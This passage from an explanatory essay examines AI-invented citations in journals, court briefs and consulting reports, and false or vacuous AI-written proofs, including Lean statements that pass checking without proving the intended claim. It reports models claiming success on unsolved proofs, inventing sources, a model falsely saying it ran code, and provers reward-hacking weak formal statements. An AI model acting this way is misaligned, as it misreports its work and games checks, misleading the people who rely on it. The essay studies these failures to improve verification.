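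Neither audit measured whether the papers' conclusions depended on the invented references. Most affected papers in the Lancet audit, 91 percent, had one or two. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, called the audit "simplistic" for treating references used as evidence the same as those that supply background. The same distinction separates steps that a conclusion depends on from idle ones. Removing an invented background reference may not change a study's result, but a review article that cites a nonexistent trial lacks some of the evidence it claims. Review articles had a 57 percent higher rate of fabrication than other papers.

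### Invented quotations in an appeal

Courts describe individual cases in more detail than a bibliographic audit can. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal rejected a plaintiff's appeal against a Los Angeles judgment. It published its opinion because of her lawyer's briefs, which he had prepared with AI tools. *AI sanctions reach CA* (2025), a legal blog post, reproduces the court's list of faults. Nearly all the quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Many of the cited cases did not discuss the topics "for which they are cited", and a few did not exist.

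Each fault needs a different check. Looking up a case by name exposes only cases that don't exist. Exposing an invented quotation requires searching the real opinion for the quoted words. A real case cited for something it never discusses passes both checks, so only a reader who knows what the case decided will catch it. According to WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and the opposing lawyers failed to notice.

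In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon writes that the plaintiff's lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the brief, then tried to check it by running it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The 21 fake quotations remained, and the court fined the lawyer $10,000.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a federal prosecutor had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstatements of what cases had decided. He had drafted it with an AI tool and failed to verify it. The court limited its sanction to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences.

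The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. By October 10, 2026, the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. The count can grow because more lawyers submit such material or because more judges look for it, and it can't show what share of all filings is affected.

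Charlotin lists fabricated and misrepresented authorities separately. The entry for one British immigration case from November 2025 records one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. A tool that only checked that each cited case exists would have missed the four misrepresentations.

### KPMG's report on AI

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on "agentic AI", AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, investigated the report's sources in June 2026. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says that only five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, and that the other 40 had fake titles.

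"Fake" may be too strong a word for some of the faulty citations. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes them as containing flawed details, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* mentions loose paraphrasing. A patient reader can still find a real document from a paraphrased title. So the count of 40 shows how unreliable the references were, but not how many sources were invented.

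The false claims in the body of the report were more serious. The report described uses of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, and all four disputed the descriptions. The examples were meant to show what AI could do, so the disputes weakened the report's argument. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The AI Incident Database notes that the tool and the extent of AI use remain unconfirmed. The Decoder suggests careless use of AI search. If so, the model would have misreported or garbled real sources as much as it invented them.

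AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* reports that EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found hallucinations in up to 60 percent of its references.

### Imitation and guessing as causes

Three chatbots, none of which searched the web, gave what amounted to invented references when Kalai and colleagues asked them for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible title and a different year, and all of them were wrong.

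Their theory of pretraining explains how such errors arise even from flawless training text. Imagine a classifier that has to separate valid statements from plausible errors, given an equal mixture of both. A language model can do this job if it accepts every statement to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies, approximately,

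generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate

The full result subtracts two terms. One is small when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. When both terms are small, a model that misclassifies 10 percent of the mixture would get at least about 20 percent of its own statements wrong. References to obscure papers should be especially hard to classify, because the wording of a title doesn't indicate whether the paper exists.

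This is a mathematical version of the imitation account. The form of a reference appears millions of times in the training text, while a particular obscure paper may appear once or not at all, so a model learns the form much better than the facts. The invented references found by Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. When the named authors were real people, they had on average 68.8 percent more publications than the people named in comparable genuine references. A model would be most likely to reproduce names that appear often in scholarly text.

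The guessing account, in which tests reward a guess over "I don't know", explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave at most partial credit. They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and penalize each wrong answer by t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. A model that is 60 percent sure a paper exists would then expect to lose three points by citing it:

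0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0

Without the penalty, its expected gain would be 0.6. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training on human feedback can have the same effect, because raters may mark down "I don't know".

The guessing argument is derived from scoring rules and assumes that developers train models to do well on tests that use them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3 percent of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt, which is what we would expect if models were trained to guess. But imitating published bibliographies would also produce references without hedges, since bibliographies don't express doubt about whether the papers they list exist. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7 percent) than when they were right (11.1 percent), so their wording carried a little information about their uncertainty.

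*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request any. If graders had taught models to add references for credit, much as a lax verifier taught a small model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, references should also appear when nobody asks for them. The result therefore counts against trained padding as the main cause, at least for formal citations in those models. The paper also calls citation hallucination "induced, not intrinsic", but the test identifies only what triggers the inventions. A model can have a strong tendency to invent references that appears only when a user asks for some.

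The same study found that citations given by at least three models were 95.6 percent accurate, compared with 16.5 percent without that filter. This makes sense if models have learned about the same real papers but invent different fakes, as in the dissertation example. It also helps explain why the California lawyer's check was weak. He gave other chatbots a finished brief to review instead of asking each one independently for sources and keeping only those they agreed on.

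Neither of the two large audits shows optimization against a verifier. They examine published text, which doesn't show which model produced a reference, how its developers trained it or what the human author changed. The audits also can't show that models have become worse. Older tests cited in *Hierarchical Memorization* found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports a figure of 7.1 percent on questions about orthopedic guidelines. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but invented references could multiply in journals even if models invent them less often, because many more authors use models.

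### After the existence check

Software can nearly eliminate references to sources that don't exist. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a design in which the model searches a database, writes its text, and marks each claim with the identifier of a document it retrieved. An ordinary program then checks that the identifier exists and replaces it with the full reference from the database, so the model never writes a reference itself. Tay points out that the model can still misrepresent what the document says.

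Suppose that out of 100 citations, 10 are invented, 15 are real but don't support the claim, and 75 are sound. Removing the invented citations leaves the number of unsupported ones at 15, but raises their share from 15 to 17 percent. If a search tool instead replaces each invented citation with a real paper on the same topic, and half of the replacements don't support the claim, the number of real but unsupported citations rises to 20. Training a model against the existence check would further reward citing real but irrelevant papers, because the check can't distinguish them from good ones.

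In some tests, models invented few or no references but made subtler errors. The ChatGPT-5 study checked 2,736 references and found few invented ones, but only 49.3 percent were correct in every detail. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared several models' citations on hypospadias, a birth defect of the urethra. All 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, were verifiable. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had no fabricated citations among its 40, but 34 of them named a guideline without enough detail to identify a document, so a reader could not check whether the document existed.

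Neither study measured whether the sources supported the claims. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that retrieve real documents. Retrieval therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, but that range doesn't separate invented authorities from misdescribed ones, and newer tools may do better. Zhao and colleagues say that real citations attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented titles, and Hosseini calls them the "bigger and more important problem". They may well be right, but neither judgment rests on a comparison of the same model or journal before and after automatic checking, so it is still unknown whether errors move to unsupported claims.

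The existence check may also become less reliable. When a published paper cites an invented source, Google Scholar can create an entry for that source from the reference list alone. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. To avoid mistaking them for real papers, they required a source known only from citations to have at least three, but an invented source could eventually be cited that often.

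Publishers' rules mostly concern whether cited works exist. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its citations are suspect. PLOS said it was exploring systematic screening, and that it doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has introduced initial sanctions for AI-related errors. Two former journal editors recommended retracting any published paper that contains a hallucinated reference. Topaz prefers a correction if the reference is incidental and retraction if the conclusions depend on it, in effect applying the deletion test.

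Court rules can require citations to be accurate as well as real. A new Florida rule requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, considered a special rule on generative AI but decided that its existing rules on accuracy were enough. It gave this reasoning in an opinion that ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after she filed an unverified AI-written brief.

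## Field evidence: false derivations and formal proofs of the wrong statement

False derivations are harder to count than invented references, because only someone who can follow the argument can find them. Most counts come from mathematics, where experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid.

### Two reports from 2025

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven reasoning models four times on each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two graders marked each solution out of seven points. All the graders had competed for their countries' olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 percent. Seven of the eleven scored below 5 percent.

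Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. In two notable exceptions, OpenAI's o3 conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution. A smaller model, o3-mini, often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". Models used as graders missed much of this, and one inflated scores by a factor of up to 22.

One of the failed proofs, by Claude 3.7, shows how such a gap can look like an argument. The problem amounts to showing that if a polynomial has n different nonzero real roots and k is less than n, then some k of the roots give a polynomial with no zero coefficient. Claude fixed the first k − 1 roots, which left at least two candidates for the last one. It showed that if both candidates made the same coefficient zero, a related quantity would also be zero. It then wrote "Continuing this logic", arrived at a contradiction,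 and concluded that one of the candidates must work.

But the two candidates can fail at different coefficients. Take the roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, with k = 3, and fix the first two:

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 3) = x³ − 7x + 6

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 2/3) = x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3

The first polynomial has no x² term and the second has no x term, so neither candidate works. The olympiad's claim is still true here, because the roots 1, −3 and −2/3 give a polynomial with no zero coefficient. Claude's proof fails at the sentence beginning "Continuing this logic", which replaces the one piece of work the problem required.

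Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to invent sources when it was stuck. All four of its attempts at the last problem cited works that the graders could not find. Petrov and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the model had learned to reason with internet access and, without it, wrote convincing citations instead of searching.

Some of the models' other habits seem to come from training on final answers. Many models put an answer in a box, as automatic answer checkers require, even when the problem asked only for a proof. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but boxed only the number 2. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. This isn't a proof, but it is a sensible strategy when only the answer counts, because a pattern in small cases is often right.

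The claims of success fit the explanation based on rewards for guessing. The models' instructions mentioned a loss of marks for skipping steps but no credit for admitting failure. The experiment didn't include a version with such credit, so it can't show how much difference the credit would have made.

The other 2025 report, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* by the research lab Transluce, describes conversations in which o3 said it had run Python code although it had no tool for doing so. In some, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. In one, it gave a large number that it said had passed primality tests. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model said it had copied the number incorrectly.

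Transluce suggested several causes, including rewards for correct answers, which could encourage a model to guess. Another was specific to this kind of model, whose private reasoning was deleted after each reply. When a user asked how the model had reached an earlier answer, it no longer had that reasoning and could only make up a plausible account. Allan Brooks's chatbot reported invented tests in much the same way. Many current models can run code, which leaves a log that someone with access can compare with what the model wrote.

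The olympiad scores were soon out of date. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's announcement that a version of Gemini officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, about four months after the American contest. By 2026, developers were testing their models on problems that no human had solved, which have no marking scheme.

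### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, describing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two borrowed from that manuscript.

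A wrong sign can invalidate a proof that depends on some quantity not being zero. For example, 3 + 3 is not zero, but 3 − 3 is. If a second paper then divides by that quantity, its conclusion has no support, even though every line of that paper may be correct. A careful reader of the second paper alone would not find the error.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes ranged from repairing proofs and correcting statements to updating one citation. With the withdrawals, that makes 17 of the 722, or 2.4 percent. This figure is weak evidence of the true error rate, because hardly anyone could have studied hundreds of research papers in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

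The way the collection was selected is another reason to expect more false results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9 percent of them. If the model had no valid result on 3,600 problems, and the checks before publication passed a false proof on 1 percent of those, then 36 of the 372 published results would be false, or about one in ten. The 1 percent is hypothetical, but the effect is the same as in the earlier example of filtering a fixed pool.

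Proof assistants can remove most of this risk. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts, roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI vouched less strongly for the rest. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) gives no error rate but notes that the accompanying documentation warned of possible mistakes in results without a formal proof.

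The sign error looks like an ordinary mistake. Mathematicians often make such slips, and anyone who redoes the calculation will find this one. The release would be a case of pseudo-rigor if many of the unformalized manuscripts rest on steps that the model asserted without deriving. Nobody has yet published an audit that could show whether they do.

### A reversed condition in a lemma

OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presents ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. Producing them would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's usual prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results.

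One of the ten concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions. The players can't communicate, but they may share entangled quantum particles. Suppose they can't win one round with certainty, and the referee plays n rounds at once. If the rounds were independent, the chance of winning all of them would shrink exponentially with n. But each player sees all n questions before answering, so a strategy can link the rounds. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance shrinks at least polynomially, but left open whether it shrinks exponentially.

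OpenAI's proof starts from Yuen's. It assumes that some strategy wins all n rounds too often and uses the players' shared quantum state after they have won a few rounds. If each player could produce a suitable version of this state knowing only their own question, the players could use it to win a single round more often than is possible. The hard part is showing that the two players' separate operations are compatible.

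Soon after the release, an audit found and repaired a reversed condition in a lemma of the written proof. As a simpler example of such an error, suppose a proof states that "if b ≥ a ≥ 0, then √(a² − b²) is a real number". This fails for a = 3 and b = 5, which give the square root of −16. The condition should be a ≥ b ≥ 0.

The damage depends on where the proof uses the lemma, so an auditor has to check every use. If the proof applies the lemma only to pairs such as a = 5 and b = 3, swapping the two letters repairs the proof without changing any later line. If it applies the lemma to a = 3 and b = 5, correcting the lemma leaves a gap in the main argument.

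OpenAI's proof relied on the lemma, or the lemma wouldn't have needed a repair. Read strictly, the written argument did not support its conclusion until somebody fixed it, but the same is true of any human proof with a misprinted inequality. The reversed condition, like the sign error, is better classed as an ordinary mistake than as pseudo-rigor. Claude's "Continuing this logic" is pseudo-rigor, because there was no omitted work that a reader could redo.

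The error also shows that a formal proof can differ from the paper that comes with it. Lean doesn't accept false lemmas, so the formal version must have stated the condition correctly or reached the theorem some other way. The Lean certificate was evidence that the theorem was true, but not that the manuscript's argument was right. A mathematician who wanted to reuse the lemma would have needed the audit.

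Yuen's reaction shows that a genuine proof can look like a fake one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumes that the result is correct but complains that the paper proving it explains the routine setup at length, then introduces the crucial step, the operation that aligns the states, deep in the text and "without any fuss or fanfare". He writes that a paper like this would normally make him suspect that its authors had something to hide, and that he sees the same pattern in many proofs by ChatGPT.

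An expert who relied on such signs would have been suspicious of a valid proof. Length and emphasis are poor guides to which steps a proof depends on, and a grader that penalized this style might reject real proofs along with empty ones. The model could have learned the style by imitating research papers, which usually begin with pages of preliminaries, or from a grader that never penalized length. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the model's training, so this example can't show which explanation is right.

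### Errors in human proofs

These errors should be compared with those in refereed human proofs. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took dozens of AI agents 24 days and uncovered errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

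So finding a mistake, or even several, doesn't distinguish machine proofs from human ones. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades, and the errors did not invalidate it. A fair comparison of error rates isn't possible yet, because formalization checks every line of a proof, while readers have only sampled OpenAI's manuscripts. The human proofs had also been in use for years, so other mathematicians would already have noticed many of the serious errors.

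When a proof fails, a human author can usually explain the idea behind the faulty step, which often helps to repair it, but a reader of a model's proof may find that the step had no idea behind it. This difference matters for pseudo-rigor. Formalization treats both cases alike, because the proof won't compile in Lean until someone supplies the missing argument.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

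Lean's guarantee is narrow but very strong. When it accepts a proof, the stated conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, given the definitions and the axioms of mathematics. An author can leave a proof unfinished with the command "sorry", but Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, which exposes the gap. A policy can't get past this check with confident wording or an invented lemma.

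The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the formal statement itself. Suppose that someone wants to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, which is true, but swaps the two limits:

```lean
theorem euler (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 39 ≤ n) (h₂ : n ≤ 0) :
    Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

Under the assumptions h₁ and h₂, n is at least 39 and at most 0, which is impossible. The line "exfalso" changes the goal from proving the conclusion to finding a contradiction, and "omega", a procedure for simple arithmetic, finds one immediately, so Lean accepts the theorem.

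The proof never uses the formula n² + n + 41. The same two lines would also prove that the value always equals 7. A theorem like this is called vacuous. It is a clear case of pseudo-rigor, because every step is valid but the result establishes nothing about prime numbers. The faulty CombiBench problem about infinite words failed in the same way.

A simple way to test whether a statement is vacuous is to look for one example that satisfies all its assumptions. When the limits are in the right order, n = 0 satisfies them, and Lean then requires a real proof, such as a check of all forty values.

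Other mismatches pass this test. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a word problem about how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. A language model translated the problem into Lean but dropped the condition that each child gets 4, so the formal version required only a number that divides 12. Lean accepted a proof for the correct answer, 3, but also one for 6, because 12 = 6 × 2.

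Someone who submitted only the answer 3 would see a correct answer with a machine-checked proof and have no reason to doubt it. The corruption test changes the answer from 3 to 6, which should make the proof impossible. It doesn't, so the proof was not supporting the answer to the original question.

### How often the statement is wrong

Lin and colleagues turned this test into an automatic detector. They replace the answer in a formal statement with a blank and give a list of candidate answers to a prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs. If the original problem has only one answer and Lean accepts two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The detector doesn't require a judge to compare the English with the Lean.

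The team rewarded the prover for finding such double proofs. During reinforcement learning, an answer with a valid proof earned 1 point, and two different answers that passed with the same proof earned 2. A well-formed attempt that proved nothing earned 0.1. In most training this reward would be disastrous because it encourages the model to exploit bad statements, but here the goal was to find those exploits.

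The team tested three freely available translation models on competition problems. They gave the provers eight candidate answers for each statement, one right and seven wrong. Lean accepted a proof for 46 percent of the statements, and the detector flagged 5.4 percent of all statements as wrong. Further runs raised the flagged share to 6.1 percent, or 225 statements.

The share among accepted statements is more relevant to a reader who sees the words "checked in Lean". Every flagged statement had at least two accepted proofs, so the first set of runs gives

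5.4 / 46 ≈ 12 percent

Nearly one accepted statement in eight therefore misrepresented its problem, and the share was highest on the hardest problems. The figure may overstate the risk for stronger systems, because the two provers were small and failed on many correct statements that a better prover could have proved. It may also understate the risk, because the detector misses any wrong statement that allows only one answer.

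Stronger translators made fewer errors. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, wrote the formal statements, the detector flagged 1.8 percent of the problems. If the same rate applied to OpenAI's roughly 325 formalized manuscripts, about six would prove something other than what they claim. This is only a rough guide, because research statements are harder to translate than competition problems, but their authors also have more reason to check them.

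Asking other models to check the translations catches most of the errors, but not all. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra read all 225 flagged statements, and both called 187 of them wrong. Both also approved 17, and reversed those verdicts only after learning that Lean had accepted two answers. That information made the question leading, but the 17 statements are wrong whatever the models concluded, because a correct translation of a problem with one answer would not allow two.

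A prover can also learn to exploit the statement during training. If it may fill in the answer itself, it can respond to "find all real x such that x² = 4" with "the set of all real x such that x² = 4". Lean accepts this because it is true, even though it doesn't solve the equation. Lin and colleagues note that this shortcut leads to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. They blocked it by letting their prover propose new answers only when all the candidates were integers or decimals.

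This resembles the shortcut that Helff and colleagues found in logic puzzles, where models listed the trains instead of giving a rule. Even a verifier that never accepts an invalid proof can therefore reward empty work. Making the proof checker stricter does not fix this, because the flaw is in the statement being proved.

The two-answer test doesn't work for most research theorems, because they have no blank to fill in. Somebody has to read the formal statement, look up each definition it uses, and decide whether the statement expresses the intended claim. Some of these definitions are surprising. In Lean's main library, Mathlib, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 2 gives zero if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. A statement written without such conventions in mind can be false, or true for a trivial reason.

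### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

A short, well-tested statement makes this reading much easier. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

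No person could have read 17 million lines in a day, and nobody had to. Lean checks the proof, which leaves the final theorem, its definitions and the axioms for people to inspect. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. In ordinary notation it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The exclusion of −2, −4, −6 and so on is part of the original hypothesis, because the function is zero at all of those points. The exclusion of 1 is a matter of bookkeeping. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there.

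A statement that predates the proof offers two kinds of protection. Other mathematicians wrote it with no particular proof in mind, and a reviewer can have Lean confirm that a new theorem matches it exactly instead of trusting the prover's own translation. Mathematicians have also used the library's definition of ζ to prove known facts, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, and a serious mistake in the definition would probably have made one of these proofs fail. The candy problem had neither safeguard, because a model had translated it from scratch and nobody had used the translation for anything else.

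Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that separate computer checks confirmed the result and its extension to a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on November 25. The first version was more than 200 times as long. Not all of the extra length was idle, because a shorter proof can state a general lemma once where a longer one repeats a calculation, but Lean accepted both versions.

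Certification also doesn't make a proof understandable. Yuen, writing about his own field, complains that the formal proof "doesn't give me any understanding". He thought he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he could not say why anyone would have tried that approach or what else it might prove. Asking ChatGPT questions for an hour did not help much.

Conferences have begun to test authors for this understanding. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference must include a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and list the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

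The video can help show whether an author understands the paper, which neither a formal proof nor a polished manuscript does. An author who can't say what the central lemma does, or why its condition points the way it does, will have trouble explaining the paper on camera. But an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and reviewers can't ask follow-up questions of a recording. They will also have many videos to watch, since the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.
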